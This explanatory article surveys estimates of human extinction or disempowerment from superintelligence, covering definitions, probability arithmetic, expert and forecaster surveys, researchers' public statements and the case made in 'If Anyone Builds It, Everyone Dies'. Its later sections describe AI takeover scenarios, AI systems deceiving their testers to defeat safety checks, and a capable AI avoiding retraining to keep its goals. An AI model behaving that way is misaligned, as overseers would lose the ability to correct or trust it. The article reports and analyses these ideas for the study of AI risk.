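# Human survival after superintelligence: the estimates, the arguments behind them, and the case for keeping some people unaugmented as a backup

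## What counts as human survival, and how an estimate of it is built

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers have argued for decades about whether humanity would survive its arrival, and many now estimate the probability. A smaller debate is about whether to keep some people unaugmented as a backup. People may one day edit their genes, connect their brains to computers or leave their bodies altogether. If most do, perhaps some should stay as they are, so that the species could recover if the alterations or the new social order failed.

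Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the survival question its modern form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards, and he asked whether anyone could guide events so that humans survived. He reasoned that a mind smarter than ours could design a still smarter one, and do it faster, and that this process could repeat. Vinge called the result the Singularity, a hypothesised period in which self-improving intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

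Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result, but added that it might not be the scariest, pointing to the ways people treat animals. So there were at least two worries from the start, that everyone dies and that people survive but no longer run the world.

### Four outcomes

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four things that could go wrong.

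- **Extinction** is the death of every human, with no survivors to rebuild from. Some surveys loosen this to a threshold, such as fewer than 5,000 people left.
- **Near-extinction** is a drastic fall in the human population that lasts for thousands of years.
- **Disempowerment** is the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, which people may survive. Cappelen and colleagues have a severe form in mind, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives.
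- **Mere loss of political control** leaves AI systems governing while people still decide a good deal for themselves.

Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the severe form of disempowerment as failures to survive. They don't count mere loss of political control.

Suppose that in 2200 eight billion people are alive, healthy and well fed, and choose their work, their partners and their religion. AI systems write the laws and command the armies, and nobody has any way of removing them, then or later. A forecaster who estimates extinction would count this future as survival, and so would Cappelen and colleagues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) would count it as an existential catastrophe, because it treats permanent disempowerment as one even when people are numerous and prosperous. Its test is whether humans keep meaningful influence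 over civilisation's long-term direction and some realistic way of regaining it.

The best-known survey of the field runs the two worries together in its wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked researchers for the probability of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024)

One survey question asks about a single compound event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two respondents can both answer ten per cent when one has extinction in mind and the other expects people to survive but be permanently and severely disempowered. Such a number is informally called P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though people differ on what counts as doom.

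Extinction also needs its own argument, because a process could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecks global institutions would need some further mechanism to reach the last survivors. How much worse extinction would be than the death of nearly everyone is a question of values. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit saw a bigger one between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone rules out all future people. Most of the appeal of a backup population comes from Parfit's view.

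The number of survivors also matters. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. The species still exists, but hardly anyone who worries about extinction would take comfort from that.

### Who counts as human

Biologists have no agreed definition of a species; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Species* puts the number of definitions at over twenty. Gyngell (2012), in *Enhancing the Species*, applies two common ones to the human future, and they soon give different answers.

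Under the biological species concept, a species is a set of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. By this definition, humanity ends when no living thing could interbreed with present people, which could happen without a disaster. Gyngell cites the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that radically enhanced people would have such different interests and behaviour that they and the unenhanced would stop seeing each other as possible mates. This barrier could divide the species even if it were entirely psychological.

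Under the evolutionary species concept, a species is a line of ancestral and descendant populations that stays distinct from other lineages. Humanity therefore survives as long as its lineage continues, even if its members change beyond recognition. On a strict reading, a species may go extinct when its lineage splits in two, so humanity could end if augmented and unaugmented people became separate lineages, even if everyone were still alive. Gyngell sets this reading aside, arguing that the main reason to value the lineage is the continued existence of persons, who would exist on both branches.

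The hard case is the upload, a mind that runs on a computer after a scan of its brain. Suppose the last biological human has died, but billions of uploads live on and remember their childhoods. Under the biological concept, humanity is over, since an upload can't have children with anybody. Under the evolutionary concept, humanity has survived if copying a brain counts as descent. Resemblance isn't enough, because membership in a lineage depends on ancestry. The Stanford entry gives the example of a son's best friend, who may look just like him and still not be family. An AI that engineers built from scratch would therefore fall outside the lineage however human its thoughts were, while an upload at least has a human ancestor. But applying the evolutionary concept to software is a choice, since biologists framed it for organisms that reproduce.

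Many philosophers define humanity by what it can do rather than by its biology. Finneron-Burns quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord's remark that the term should include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. On either view, humanity survives in the world of uploads. Finneron-Burns disagrees, because she defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, replacement by uploads ends humanity even if they do everything people do. She argues from kinship that it matters to us who makes the discoveries, even if it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos. That seems a fair account of why living people would mind, but it gives an upload no reason to agree.

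This dispute affects real forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out speakers' reasoning about AI risk, includes four who hold that machines can carry Earth-origin life and the human legacy beyond Earth, even if biological humans die. Torres calls the wish to replace *Homo sapiens* with such successors a form of "pro-extinctionism". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for AI developers, leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations remained, because the answer would barely change present safety work.

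Whether uploads count as human can greatly change an estimate. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 50% chance that everyone eventually uploads by choice, and a 40% chance that biological people persist. The probability of human extinction is then 10% if uploads count as human and 60% if they don't.

### How the numbers multiply

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. The usual way to estimate extinction by that route is to cut it into steps and multiply:

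P(extinction by this route) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover given superintelligence) × P(extinction given takeover)

The second and third terms are conditional estimates, meaning that each gives the probability of an event if an earlier one has happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone puts the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 80%, the chance of a takeover if it arrives at 30%, and the chance that a takeover eventually kills everyone at 20%. That person could honestly give five different answers to what sounds like one question.

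| What the person reports | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, if superintelligence arrives | 0.3 | 30% |
| Takeover following superintelligence by 2100, whether or not people survive | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| Extinction, if a takeover happens | 0.2 | 20% |
| Extinction by takeover, if superintelligence arrives | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |
| Extinction by takeover, with superintelligence by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 4.8% |

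This person's beliefs are the same in every row. Two people who share them could give estimates of 30% and 4.8%, and a newspaper could mistakenly report a sixfold disagreement.

The choice of time horizon also changes the estimate. If the chance of superintelligence by 2040 is only 30%, the final figure drops from 4.8% to 1.8%. The period over which deaths are counted matters too. Suppose a takeover has a 5% chance of killing everyone within ten years, rising to 20% only over the following centuries. The chance of a takeover followed by extinction within ten years is then 1.2%. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that avoiding extinction for a fixed period and avoiding it for good are different events, and that a probability is of little use without its time horizon.

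Some estimates depend on unstated conditions. Someone who gives a 30% chance of takeover might be assuming that developers and governments will try hard to prevent one. If the same person would say 60% without that effort, the chance of extinction by this route doubles to 9.6%.

The formula also omits some routes to catastrophe. AI could help people kill everyone through engineered disease or war without seizing power itself, so those routes need their own terms. Humans could also lose control without any seizure of power, by handing over one decision after another. Sienicki and Sienicki keep a separate branch for such gradual catastrophes and warn against dropping it unless one means to set its probability to zero. AI could also be dangerous before it becomes superintelligent. *ARCHES* gives the example of a virus, which can destroy a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than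 the immune system can respond.

Cappelen and colleagues base their estimate on four ways humanity could survive: science stalls before AI becomes powerful enough, humanity bans the research, powerful AI turns out to have goals that spare us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. A ninefold difference in each safeguard's chance of failing therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly call this a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of *survival*, which differs only about threefold (99.99% against 34%). Their estimate covers a few thousand years, much longer than most forecasters have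 in mind.

The condition "once the ones before it have failed" matters because safeguards can share a weakness. A single fault or event can then defeat several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, AI systems that learn to deceive their testers could defeat both the effort to give them good goals and the effort to catch the bad ones. If detection then works only 10% of the time instead of 50%, the chance that all four safeguards fail rises from 6.25% to 11.25%. Multiplying four separately estimated failure rates, as if the safeguards were independent, will usually give a result that is too optimistic.

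The probabilities to be multiplied still have to be estimated. One source is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of past cases, called the reference class. Choosing a reference class is hard because no past case matches superintelligence, and it is unclear whether it is more like a new machine or a new species arriving on an island. Another source is the judgement of AI researchers or of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

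### Augmentation and the unaugmented backup

Augmentation means changing human capacities, and it has three main forms. Gene editing alters DNA, and when doctors edit an embryo, the change can pass to that person's descendants. Implants connect devices to the body or brain. Vinge thought that even a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Uploading leaves the body behind. The three forms have different implications under the species concepts above. An implant does not affect a person's ability to have children with other people, heavy gene editing might gradually remove it, and uploading removes it immediately.

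Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer way to reach the Singularity than building AI. By the end of his essay he was no longer sure, partly because a reviewer had pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite". In his best case, humans become their own successors and treat the "stay-behinds", those who remain unaltered, kindly.

In that picture, the stay-behinds are people to treat decently, while the backup proposal gives them a function. Unaugmented humans are people whose genes, brains and bodies have not been altered to exceed the ordinary human range. People who wear glasses or have been vaccinated still count as unaugmented. A backup population is a group that stays apart, or stays different, so that it can continue the species if the majority is lost. An unaugmented backup relies mainly on difference. For example, if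 most people had implants that ran the same software, one faulty update could disable all the implants at once. People without implants would escape the direct harm from this common-cause failure.

Under the biological species concept, the unaugmented would be all that was left of humanity once everyone else had changed enough. Under the evolutionary concept, they would be one of several human branches, useful as a backup. In both cases, keeping such a group would mostly affect the last term of the takeover formula, the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If it halved that chance from 20% to 10%, the chance of extinction by takeover would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%, while the chance of a takeover would remain 24%.

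## What surveys, forecasters and AI researchers estimate

Published estimates of the danger range from below 0.01% to 99.999999%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in the questions asked and in who chose to answer.

### The 2026 expert panel

The newest systematic forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's ninth round of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panellists' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years.

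The experts answered under two assumptions about the year 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their median answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a tiny base. All six figures are conditional, so quoting the 10% alone omits the assumption behind it. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether deaths would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected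 smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

These figures imply an upper limit on the probability of extinction, though they don't estimate it directly. The human population can't fall from eight billion to zero by 2100 without losing at least a tenth of its members in some five-year period. So if the experts are consistent, their median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction before 2100 is at most 10%, even with rapid progress, and it could be far lower.

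The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to roughly 30%.

Estimates are much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%, and superforecasters gave 70%, despite their reputation for dismissing AI risk.

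"Catastrophe" can also mean something much milder. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of 24 categories of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so it could count without killing anyone.

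### AI safety leaders

People who work full time on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked people due to attend, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people said 70% or more.

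The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and the respondents' comments show that they didn't agree on what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such a future might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of the present kind were around. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now. The 25% therefore doesn't show how likely these 59 people think extinction is.

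The estimates may also reflect who attended, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had then given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas. The organisers accepted that the event drew a particular crowd, but thought many guests had answered before reading the memos. Even among these guests, the highest estimate was nineteen times the lowest.

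### AI researchers at large

A far broader sample is three years old. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, her team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace writes in *FAQ* (2025) that 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part.

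Her team randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the main question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The broadest version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause either outcome, with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

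Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5%. The median was 10% for the remaining version, which specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause. This estimate should not be higher than the one for all causes, because AI could also bring about the same outcome in other ways, such as a war fought with AI weapons. Respondents were assigned to versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that describing a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

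Every respondent also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, assuming machines come to outperform people at every task. The median was again 5%. Grace and her co-authors found that, depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Critics have called the survey alarmist, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Grace has good evidence against this bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. More tellingly, the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines, and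 excluding everyone with a strong interest in the topic doesn't change the headline figure. But the fact that people who had barely considered the question gave the same median is also a reason to doubt that the 5% reflects expert judgement.

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 she described the new results as "coming soon", and in November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. The 5% that newspapers still quote is what researchers thought in autumn 2023, and their views may have changed after three years of very fast progress.

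### The 2022 tournament and its later check

Experts and skilled forecasters have debated this question directly on a large scale only once, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, earning money if they succeeded. The experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

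The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also gives the two groups' estimates for disasters from all causes combined. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction by 2100, the experts said 6% and the superforecasters said 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice as high for catastrophe but six times as high for extinction, and much of the disagreement was over whether a disaster would kill everyone. Few people on either side changed their minds after months of paid debate.

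Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. The participants' estimates for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. These percentiles exclude seven people who answered exactly zero.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with these answers and shows that both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon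 capture than anyone has delivered. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of either group did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change.

The superforecasters' errors about AI progress are some reason to doubt their extinction estimates, but they don't prove those estimates wrong. The errors concern how soon powerful AI arrives, which is the first term in the takeover formula, and the 2026 panel shows that experts raise their risk estimates when they assume fast progress. Anyone who estimated 0.38% in 2022 because AI seemed far off should have raised that estimate by now. But AI's performance in a mathematics contest doesn't show whether it would kill everyone once it became powerful enough. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

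Waiting longer will not help much either in judging which forecasts were better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare them. If humanity survives to 2100, forecasters who put extinction at 3% will have given that outcome a 97% chance, and those who put it at 0.38% will have given it 99.62%. The second probability is only 1.03 times the first, so survival would barely favor the more optimistic group.

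### The dispute of September 2026

Until September 2026, few people outside the field knew that AI researchers discussed such estimates. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake.

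Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him agreeing that AI "could kill all humans" and putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". His estimate is unusually clear for this subject because it refers to literal extinction, covers the period to about 2036, and is unconditional.

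Several colleagues backed the warning, and news reports tended to bundle their statements with Hubinger's figure. Their own words are more varied:

- Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He gave no number.
- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to find the narrow path between the bad outcomes. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces this post and several others.
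- Anna Wang of Anthropic called the concern common among her peers and said there was no viable scientific plan for dealing with AI that improves itself. She gave no number either.
- Paul Christiano, a longstanding safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

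Christiano's fuller statement, in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, gives conditional estimates in words. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, "most people could die", which leaves open both whether the deaths would occur and whether some people would survive. In 2023 he estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Lists of P(doom) figures usually cite the 50%.

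Some onlookers thought the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But Coxon had little to gain, since he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The same can't be said of colleagues who stayed, although Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his own equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. Even if all of them are sincere, their forecasts may be wrong.

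Gold (2026) makes a better criticism in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that when a head of alignment science says "10%", the public hears an expert measurement. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, Gold argues, and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise complains that a percentage lends authority to a wild claim. Such figures are also easily misreported. Shendruk herself gives Hubinger's 10% as the chance of destruction by 2030, but he had said within a decade, which allows about six more years.

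Gold is right that no observed extinctions support these estimates, but that is as true of a reassuring 0.01% as of 10%. Dropping the numbers would also leave phrases like "could kill us all", which two people can accept even if one means a 1% chance and the other means 60%. The most useful part of Hubinger's post may be the sentence after the number, because other researchers can check it. In it, he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

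The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, called it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, because he doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. Timothy Gowers (2026), also a mathematician, wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he was far too uncertain to argue for any position. He added that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme view.

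### The best-known individual figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades, as quoted in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. He explained in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50%, and that 10–20% was his estimate with everything considered. The lower estimate is therefore already a compromise, and averaging it with other experts' estimates may count the more optimistic views twice. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

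Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is often listed beside Hinton with an estimate of 10–25%, but his estimate covers catastrophes other than human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as describing the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Either description could include a permanent dictatorship that didn't kill everyone.

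The same caution applies to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who in 2023 put the chance of AI turning out "catastrophic" at 20%. He based this partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. His estimate of the risk if such AI arrives must have been well above 20%.

Elon Musk's estimate is the vaguest. Axios reports it as a risk of up to 20%, without giving a time horizon or a separate definition of the risk.

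Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is at the low end. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts his P(doom), which covers AI taking over the planet as well as destroying humanity, below 0.01%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the high end, with a 99.999999% chance of AI wiping humanity out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives his figure as 99.99%. That changes humanity's chance of survival from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand, a ten-thousandfold difference between news stories, so the extra nines are best read as emphasis.

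LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree however the terms are defined, but other gaps between estimates disappear once it is clear what each one measures. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly accepts his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction given takeover. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's figure, though Greenblatt's estimate covers extinction within three centuries.

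### The answers of 241 language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's broadest question. He ran each model five times at every setting it offered, and asked for a probability, a 90% range, a main cause and a short explanation. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88% of answers.

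This close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if 241 people had reached it separately, because developers train these models on much the same human writing, including the surveys, the newspaper stories about them and the arguments over them. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate, as one would expect if the number came from memory, though it did extend the range upward. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

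Such agreement is weak evidence when the models' errors are correlated. By a standard formula, if every pair of models has errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging 241 of them is about as informative as averaging two independent ones. The 0.5 is invented for illustration, but the true correlation is probably high.

Two findings are harder to explain as echoes of human writing. First, the models' median is twice the researchers' median of 5%, so the models aren't simply repeating the best-known survey result, although plenty of human writing mentions 10%. Second, more expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk treats price as a rough stand-in for capability and leaves open whether more capable models have information about themselves that weaker ones lack. The higher estimates could equally come from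 differences in training. Someone could test this by training a model on text without published estimates and then asking it the question. Until then, the 10% is better evidence of what people have written than of what AI will do.

### Comparing the estimates

| Who and when | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% (median) |
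| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | 2% (median) |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | 25% (median), 34% (mean) |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
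| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Thirty years | None quoted | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None quoted | None quoted | 10–25% |
| Musk | Undefined | None quoted | None quoted | Up to 20% |
| LeCun | AI takes over or destroys humanity | None quoted | None quoted | Under 0.01% |
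| Yampolskiy | AI wipes out humanity | None quoted | None quoted | 99.99% or more |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% (median) |

The only rows that estimate the chance of extinction alone by a stated date are those for the tournament's experts, its superforecasters, Hubinger and Hinton. Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than a direct comparison with the experts' 3% suggests, because his covers ten years and theirs covers nearly eighty.

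Estimates vary at least as much with the group surveyed as with the question asked. On similar questions, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and safety leaders 25%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a median of about 50% among people about to hear a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares himself gave the talk, to promote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who choose to attend such a talk on a weekday evening are not a representative sample. Selection also affected the tournament, where about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

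After the Harvard talk the median was about 70%, but 54 of the 89 people who answered both times chose the same option as before, and the mean rose by only six points. Respondents had to pick one of seven ranges, so a few people switching ranges could shift the median by twenty points. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% moved up and none moved down, while two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up.

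The Harvard question also added a sentence to the researchers' wording, telling people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. That alone might raise their answers considerably, since it rules out a ban and effective regulation, two of the ways humanity could survive.

Wording had its most striking effect in a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When people gave extinction risks as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. Percentages encourage answers between 1 and 99, whereas odds let people express very small chances in familiar phrases such as "one in a million". A member of the institute's staff expected a much smaller effect among experts, because most had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That seems reasonable, but even an effect a thousand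 times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. This could matter for the experts' 3% and the researchers' 5%, because both groups were thinking in percentages.

Hinton had just given an estimate of 10–20% when he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". LeCun, on the opposite side of the debate, also calls any estimate a wild guess.

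Grace, too, would treat her survey's results as rough estimates. She still thinks the survey was worth doing, because its thousands of answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments have to decide how fast to let AI develop, and that they will act on somebody's guess whether or not anyone writes it down.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field at once. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky think nearly all of the experts' figures are much too low, for reasons unrelated to polling.

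## The view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI is a California non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades. The book's central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

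Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to be certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but few people would stop to add that. The book's central statement gives no probability, but *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay that disputes it, reads the book as implying one above 90%.

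That figure is conditional on someone building superintelligence soon and with present methods, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's unconditional 10%. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would like humanity to build superintelligence one day, but only after people understand far more about how to do it.

### From training to extinction

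The argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern AI with gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals into it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, and gradient descent can't distinguish between them.

*IABIED Book Review* illustrates this with a 2022 experiment in a video game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. It had learned the wrong goal, which had earned the same reward in training as the right one.

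Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, including a taste for sweet food. But people came to want sweetness for its own sake, and now they make sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, which its developers train to delight users. Once Mink is powerful, it turns out to like strings of gibberish best. The gibberish replaces delighted users for Mink roughly as sucralose replaces fruit for people.

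The problem in CoinRun is easy to fix by moving the coin around during training. Retraining may not work on a much more capable system, because an AI that understands how retraining would change its goals has a reason to avoid it. Most people would refuse a drug that made them care only about how many descendants they had. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can only practise on AI that is too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to take over will be in a new situation, and nobody will be able to correct its goals if they are wrong. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

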